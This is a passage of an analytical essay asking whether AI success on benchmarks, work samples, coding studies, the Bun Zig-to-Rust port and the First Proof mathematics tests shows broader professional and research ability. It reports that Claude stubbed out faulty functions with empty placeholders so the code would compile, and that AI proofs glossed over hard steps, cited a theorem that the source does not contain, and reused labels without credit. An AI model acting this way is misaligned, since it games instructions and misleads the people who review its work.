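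Even with the instructions, only one of the three models asked at the start of the vomiting case about chronic illness or regular medicines. None did without the instructions. Four cases, each run once per model and condition, are too few for firm conclusions, and Hua and colleagues call the work a demonstration. It matters for Premise 3 that people wrote the instructions. They had already decided what a first conversation with a patient is for, and the models carried out that plan fairly well.

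Better software may supply some of what the models lack. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, an Arabic press report, describes a randomized study in which 2,400 adults in China without medical training used either ordinary web search or LungDiag, a tool that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of lung disease. LungDiag users answered 81.2% of the diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for web search users. The gain was again smaller for deciding how urgently a patient needed care, 53.4% compared with 47.1%. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford study, so the same model can help people much more in one setting than in another. These cases were hypothetical too, and covered only one branch of medicine.

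Some evidence comes from real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before their appointments. In more than half of cases, its suggestions included the diagnosis doctors later confirmed. Using real patients answers Goh's worry about invented illnesses, but doctors watched the conversations live and remained responsible for the patients' care.

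Exam success may represent diagnosis better than it represents any other part of medicine. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, a doctor who teaches medicine accepts that models now match or beat doctors at many difficult diagnoses. He is less confident about management, the choice of tests and treatments when several are reasonable. For example, of two 68-year-old men with early-stage prostate cancer, one may prefer to avoid the side effects of surgery while the other cannot bear to wait and see. An answer key can list their diagnosis, but the better treatment depends on what each man cares about, which a doctor often has to help him work out.

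### Samples of professional work

Work samples avoid the worry about invariance by testing models on the job itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from OpenAI, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, whose former employers include hospitals, banks and law firms. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours on average to do one.

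For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so some of the judgments were a matter of taste. The 47.6% is also an average over occupations. A law firm would need the results for legal tasks alone and some measure of how bad the failures were, because one disastrous contract can lose more money than several good ones save.

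In the same month, a different sample of work gave a very different result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. Evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720, which was 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

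Some of the difference comes from the length of the work. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The kind of work probably matters more. Many projects called for video, sound or three-dimensional design, and models were bad at checking such products for mistakes. One model produced an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Nearly 18% of the AI products had corrupted files. Models did much better at writing reports, making logos and coding interactive charts.

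The low score is therefore weak evidence that the models reason badly. A model that analyzes a building's requirements perfectly will still fail if it cannot see that its drawings are inconsistent. GDPval's higher score is likewise weak evidence that the models can do whole jobs. Both sets of results are a year old, and current models may do much better. Mazeika and colleagues already found steady improvement from one model to the next, though nearly all of the projects remained unfinished.

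The tests' omissions matter more to Premise 3, because newer models cannot change them. GDPval excludes work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. It also states each task fully in the request, whereas professionals often have to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its performance fell. People would presumably do worse too, but a professional can ask the client or a colleague, and the test doesn't allow for that.

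The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Its builders also made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to finish each project. Someone had therefore already chosen the problem and decided what counted as a good result. The freelancer's most valuable contribution may have come before the brief was written, perhaps in persuading a shop owner who wanted an animated advertisement that she needed a simpler website instead.

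A defender of Premise 3 can argue that a system that succeeded across such varied work would also have the missing abilities. Mazeika and colleagues similarly think that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted too closely to the test, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs as they arose. This is plausible, and a high score on their index would support it far better than a high score on a bar exam. But separate training on each category of work could produce the same score. Mazeika and colleagues also accept that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they had to exclude.

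## Passing tests and software engineering

Software is a good field to look for the abilities that samples of professional work leave out, because programmers keep detailed records of what they do. Version-control systems log every change to a program, who proposed it and who approved it.

A software engineer's job includes at least three kinds of work. Suppose a city library needs software to manage its loans. Writing code that passes given tests might mean writing a function that takes a loan date and a list of holidays and returns a due date three weeks later, or the next open day if the library is closed then. Someone has already decided what the function should do. Maintaining the system means keeping it working, and easy to change, for years. If the library opens a branch with its own holidays, a programmer has to find and fix every place where the code assumes a single calendar, without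 making future changes harder. The library also has to decide what to build. If people keep returning books late, the solution might be reminder messages, longer loans or something unrelated to software.

SWE-bench includes a little maintenance, since its tasks involve changing existing programs. But each task ends when the tests pass, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the change holds up a year later.

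### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a programmer's main product is an understanding of the program, which the code and its documentation cannot fully capture. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the library's system knows how the code relates to what happens at the loans desk, why each part is the way it is, and where a new requirement fits best.

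Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a successful compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full program text, thorough documentation and group A's advice. Even so, several of its major proposals made no use of facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

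Group B's patches might have passed every test of the new language features. The harm would have appeared later, as each further change took longer than it should have. If Naur is right, a benchmark that only checks whether the tests pass leaves out much of what makes a programmer valuable.

An AI agent may not need a theory, because it can quickly reread a large program and run all the tests after every change. A tireless reader might not have overlooked the documented facilities that Group B missed. But the agent would also need to tell a good change from a clumsy one that works, because tests only check behavior that somebody thought of testing and rarely show whether a change fits the design.

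A more serious challenge to Naur is that an agent might quickly build a theory from the code. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics recalls first taking Naur to mean that a program's structure carries the theory, then realizing on rereading that he places it only in programmers' minds. If well-designed code does carry much of the theory, a careful reader could recover it. Naur's evidence is a few cases involving human teams, so it cannot rule this out for machines. Some facts are still likely to be missing from the code. For example, the library's system might never make a book due on a Monday because a delivery van used to block the entrance that day. If no file mentions the van, an agent would have to think to ask about the rule.

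### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they are well placed to judge whether a change fits. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

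The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

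Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported bug. Better test scores did not always mean more usable patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code, but the share that maintainers would accept barely changed.

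METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. OpenAI notes that benchmarks of this kind take their tasks from projects where contributors and maintainers often discussed a change at length. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check by METR supported this, but audits of SWE-bench have since found many tests that reject correct code, so the real gap may be smaller. Newer models may also write better code. The study is good evidence that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, but weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

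### Whether developers work faster

The gap may help explain a surprising result from early 2025, when the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

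Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still thought it had saved 20%. Naur's account is consistent with AI being least helpful to people who already understood their programs so well. But the trial did not vary how well developers knew a project, and Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown.

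A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, gives a 6% speedup for the whole group.

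METR considers these data unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

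METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, and developers found it hard to record their hours when they did other work while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but cannot say by how much.

People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. It makes sense that value would rise less than speed, since a programmer who builds three features in the time one used to take has gained little if users needed only one.

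### More code and less review

Company records avoid the problem of developers picking which tasks to submit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the program. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, slightly more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

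Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Developers also chose how much to use the tools, and busy developers may have used AI more because they had more to do.

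The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose, although He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or bugs in new AI-written code.

Human review did not keep up at the company, which had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public AI projects, people also typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That difference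 disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

Less review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company, and developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. But a change can damage a program's design without anyone needing to undo it. For example, if the library's code contained five separate copies of the holiday calendar, nobody would notice until the new branch opened. The evidence cited by He and colleagues is mixed. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that programmers rewrite or remove agents' code more than other code. But in a controlled experiment, developers who extended code that others had written with AI found it no harder to maintain.

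Adopting AI also raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Naur's account would lead us to expect this difference, because old programs contain many decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study by He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. The researchers chose a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so they think other companies would probably see smaller gains.

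### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much output grew for developers who adopted tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, or agents that work alone.

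| Output | Multiple of expected output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, much of it human. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and the new effort stays the same, then

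gain at this stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much this stage depends on the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of effort at this stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because someone still has to review the code and get it ready for release.

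The model fits the data, but it does not show that human judgment is what holds releases back. Several other explanations are possible:

- Lines and commits are poor units of work. An agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50, and save its changes more often.
- Releases take time. A project that a developer began after adopting an agent may not be ready yet.
- A release with ten improvements counts the same as a release with one.
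- The people who take up a new tool may be about to start a burst of coding anyway. Matching developers on their recent activity reduces this problem but may not remove it.
- Some programmers write software only for themselves, and companies' internal software is largely missing from the data.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data cannot show why. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may have needed more time to find them. People may also have already had most of the apps they wanted. In that case the mistake was in deciding what to build, and developers probably made most of those decisions themselves.

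These findings are limited evidence against Premise 3, the claim that solving set tasks represents or brings with it the rest of the work, because they concern people working with AI, and a person usually reviewed the code and chose the project. An AI system that could do those jobs well would still have faced the same bottleneck if nobody let it do them.

### The port of Bun

Some of the best evidence that AI can handle a whole program comes from Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner was the only engineer directing the work, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Anthropic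 owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, which suggests the company trusts the result.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The copies then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and worked through the failures in Bun's test suite. Sumner merged the new version once it had passed every test on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

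Part of the job required more than translation. Zig leaves programmers to decide when to free each piece of memory, while Rust requires code to make clear how long each piece will be in use. This was often not explicit in the Zig code, so copies of Claude traced how the program used every field of data and recorded the answers for other copies to follow. Naur would have counted that knowledge as part of the theory of the program, and Claude recovered much of it from the code. But Claude also had help from Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read over the results and monitored the work for most of the 11 days, which was more attention than group B ever got from group A.

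A port is a limited test of design because the old program is a nearly complete specification. One can run it to see what the new version should do in almost any situation. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, were written in a third language, so they could run on the new version unchanged. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls this a crucial factor in making the rewrite possible. The new version also kept the old architecture. Sumner asked for code that closely resembled the original so that his team could still understand it, which also preserved their theory of the program.

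Sumner had already made the decisions that required the most judgment. He concluded that memory bugs were common enough to justify drastic action, considered C++ and stricter coding rules, settled on Rust, and chose to convert everything at once. Claude did some design work within that plan, such as working out how to divide the program into about 100 packages without circular dependencies. It sometimes needed correcting. When Sumner told it to get the packages to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which met the wording of the instruction but not its purpose. It stopped doing this after he changed the instructions.

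The tests missed some mistakes, and the team has found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. In one case, Claude used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. Nineteen known faults is few for a program of this size, so the port is excellent evidence that AI can carry out a huge, well-specified job. It is modest evidence about maintenance, because nobody has yet spent years changing the new code, and it shows very little about whether Claude would have known that Bun needed rewriting.

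### AI in the companies' own research

AI companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". People also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

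Anthropic went further in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading research usually involves deciding what to try next and when to abandon an approach, so the figure, if accurate, would be real evidence for Premise 3. But it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might count a decision as Claude's when a researcher had already shaped it.

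Both companies are measuring their own products and benefit from reporting progress. The 26% figure also doesn't show who chose the projects. It could rise simply because researchers hand over more work after deciding what they want to find out.

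## Proving given statements and mathematical research

We can tell who chose a research problem more easily in mathematics than inside an AI company, because a theorem has an exact statement and mathematicians usually record who proposed it and who proved it. AI systems are now very good at proving statements that people give them. Whether this supports Premise 3 depends on where the statements come from and how much of the research happens before anyone writes them down.

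### From contest problems to open ones

Olympiad problems are the first step up from final-answer problems because they also require a full proof. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out in *From Solvers to Research* (2026). A year later an OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Olympiad, which leaves little room for improvement at this level. Tests of formal proof also leave little room for improvement. On October 29, 2026, four systems shared first place on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) with 100%.

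Olympiad problems are still artificial. Their writers make sure that a gifted teenager can solve each one in an hour or two with school methods, so contestants know a lot about where to look for a solution.

Unpublished lemmas are closer to research. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician needs in order to prove a larger one. Because it is chosen for that purpose, it may have no neat proof, and proving it may take specialist knowledge from recent papers. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody has published. But a mathematician has already established that the statement is true and has a fairly short proof.

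In an open problem, the statement may be false, so the solver has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. The methods needed may also not exist yet.

Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy and a claim to have solved an open problem are different achievements, not levels on a single scale. The claim also requires evidence that the result is new and a record of how much people helped. At each of these steps, though, the solver starts with a statement that someone else has written.

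### First Proof's three components of research

First Proof, the project that began with ten questions from eleven mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished lemmas. In their February 2026 paper, Abouzaid and colleagues say that mathematical research includes three components:

- creating and selecting the questions to study
- developing new theories for approaching them, including new definitions and frameworks
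- finding answers to the chosen questions and proving that they are correct

First Proof states that it tests only the last part of mathematical research, proving a given statement. It illustrates what this leaves out with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process by which such objects change. An AI system given the conjecture together with Thurston's and Hamilton's ideas would have a much smaller task than one given the conjecture alone.

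The first batch had ten questions, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Before publishing them, Abouzaid and colleagues tested about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer that the team hadn't known about. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try the questions. Participants ran their own tests, and nobody formally graded the results.

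The Sociable reports that in the organizers' own trials, models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI spent a week on the questions with a model it was still training. The company first said that at least five of the proofs were probably right, then raised the number to six, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. Human experts worked with the model during that week, so even the correct proofs don't show what it could have done alone.

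### The second batch

The organizers tightened the rules for the next round, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and recorded in advance what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find. According to Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, there were about 20 candidate problems. The contributors gave them to several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organizers eventually chose.

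The organizers ran the four competing systems themselves. Each had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with internet access but no human help. Three were harnesses built at universities, and the fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, then assessed the answers without knowing which system had written them. They could rate a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A rating of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without further review. Bad writing or missing citations alone could not make a correct solution fail.

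| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Across all four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports "at least seven", but the editors' decisions give exactly seven. ProofCouncil's graded score was six, but it returned nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was also ProofCouncil's main model, produced an essentially flawless solution to that problem, so the organizers think ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best system "six or seven". First Proof (2026) must also have been counting seven for June when it announced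 in October that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems, reaching nine.

### What the referees found

The solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest ones. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material, then covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph and some irrelevant citations. On Problem 4, it attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper doesn't contain that theorem. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove.

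This makes wrong proofs hard to spot, because a reader who checks a few steps will probably find those steps correct. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was how hard the solutions were to check. Research cited in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) similarly describes AI-written proofs as wordy and too focused on local details.

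The systems did best when a similar theorem already existed. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands by proving that a strip of paper can be given a half-twist and joined at its ends only if its length is more than √3 (about 1.73) times its width. For First Proof, he restated the problem for surfaces made of triangles whose edges may stretch or shrink, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new version, all by adapting his proof. Two of them reused his labels without citing his paper, which referees would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission.

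Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. The systems found a relevant argument and carried it over to a different setting. Mathematicians do this all the time, so it is a research skill, but a much smaller achievement than finding the original argument.

Some solutions were more original. Problem 5 is to determine whether a curve that fluctuates under constant random noise, and gets an extra push wherever it crosses zero, can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behavior. The mathematicians who contributed the problem needed four to five weeks to solve it and combined the knowledge of several specialists. ProofCouncil's solution cost $313. It used a known technique differently from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three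 referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Problem 3 shows that a passing solution can still miss the most important idea. Some weights sum to 1, and each is included in a total independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total is at least p with probability at least p. With three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are included. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails.

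Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had connected it with an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers, and used known results on that conjecture to prove that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. They thought noticing this connection was the most important part of their proof. ProofCouncil didn't find the connection, but it proved that 1/k works for every whole number k, that 2/k works when k is at least 6, and that every p between 1/3 and 1 fails except 1/2. The referees passed this partial answer and thought the result about 2/k was probably new. The human answer is also partial, but the connection lets other mathematicians use progress on one problem to make progress on the other.

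### What the contributors had already done

Some of the passing solutions depended heavily on what the contributors had put into the problem statements. Problem 7 was to determine whether a certain geometric object can be shrunk to a point. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed it, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the object, and that anyone who understood the definition could work out the object's properties fairly easily. He and his coauthors found the answer in a few hours. All four systems found it too, but the problem statement included the definition, so they had done the part that Sarkar considered easy.

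Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11. Their months include finding out what to prove, while the model received the exact statement. Greene and McCoy had been working on a broader conjecture. In 2020 they managed to prove only a special case, and in 2023 they realized that they could prove something stronger. A fairer comparison of speed would give another mathematician only the statement and measure how long the proof took.

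Human effort was also a poor predictor of the systems' results. No system made substantial progress on Guth's proposition, which he estimated he had proved in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

These cases are evidence against the stronger version of Premise 3, that solving set tasks represents the whole of research. They don't rule out the weaker version, that a system that succeeds at proofs will also have the other abilities, because nobody asked the systems to propose a definition or choose a question. First Proof's organizers say they have no concrete proposals for testing those abilities.

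### The third batch

The next round of testing took place from October 2 to 5, 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems and a new 12-page limit on the human proofs. Thirty reviewers again judged anonymous solutions, but they now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that an average of at least 0.5 counted as solving the problem. A wrong answer could lose points, which favored leaving a problem blank when a system's confidence was low.

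| System | Models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself, with a single prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege left some problems blank, so its score reflects caution as well as ability. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reviewers found major errors in everything Humanize submitted, and thought it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

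Extra computing power helped but was expensive. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. Spending more also did not guarantee a better result. Humanize cost about $2,000, and MerLean, which used Astra for at least part of its work, solved fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt.

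The same kind of system solved more problems for less money than in June, when the runs of ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $3,200 and $117 respectively. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, whereas three had gone unsolved in June. Citation was substantially better, but reviewers still found it adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. Exposition remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for it.

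Another system, UCLA's Ansatz, is harder to compare with these. Jiang and colleagues report that it settled nine of the ten October problems, but its own language-model verifier judged the solutions and no expert has graded them, so the result is weaker evidence than acceptance by expert referees. Their experiments give reason to doubt model review. In a version of Ansatz whose agents reviewed their own work, the agents rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A separate verifier later re-examined 206 of the accepted ones and rejected 20. Those 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

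### What ten problems can establish

Even perfect grading leaves a lot of uncertainty with so few problems. Suppose that a system solves k of n problems, and that the problems are a random sample from some larger collection. A standard way to estimate the share of the whole collection that it would solve is the Wilson interval. With p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

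GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems, so the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on such problems is (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. ProofCouncil solved 9 of 10, which gives an interval of about 60% to 98%.

The two intervals overlap, but both systems attempted the same problems, so we can compare them more directly. According to Jiang and colleagues, ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of these four problems, and a split of three to one or more lopsided would occur 10 times in 16. October's results alone are therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better at finding correct proofs. Humanize's score of zero is more informative, since its 95% interval reaches only about 28%.

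The intervals also assume that the problems were sampled at random, and First Proof's were not. Its organizers chose problems from different fields that had short human proofs, and in June they used only problems that several models had already failed to solve in 30 minutes. Requiring a short proof favors the systems compared with typical research questions, if longer proofs are harder, while excluding problems that models had already solved works against them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* samples conjectures at random, which makes it clearer which collection a success rate describes, though many of the conjectures may be ones that nobody can yet settle.

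Combining ProofCouncil's June and October results gives a narrower interval of about 58% to 92%, based on 16 of 20 problems solved if its June score is taken as 7. But this interval doesn't describe a single system, because ProofCouncil's main model changed from GPT-5.5 Pro to versions of GPT-6 Astra between the rounds. The problems, page limit and scoring also changed. Adding the first batch would be even worse, since participants ran their own tests and some had human help. The changes between June and October also make the rise in ProofCouncil's score only rough evidence of progress. The October problems may have been easier, though the longer page limit suggests otherwise.

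### Hard problems with known answers and open ones

Progress has been even faster on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% on the original 50 problems when the section appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The problem sets differ slightly, but corrections to a minority of problems could not explain most of a rise that large.

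AI systems have also produced striking results on open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists many from this year. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude's help, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. He released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. The same month he posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without outside force, but no one had independently checked that proof when the list appeared.

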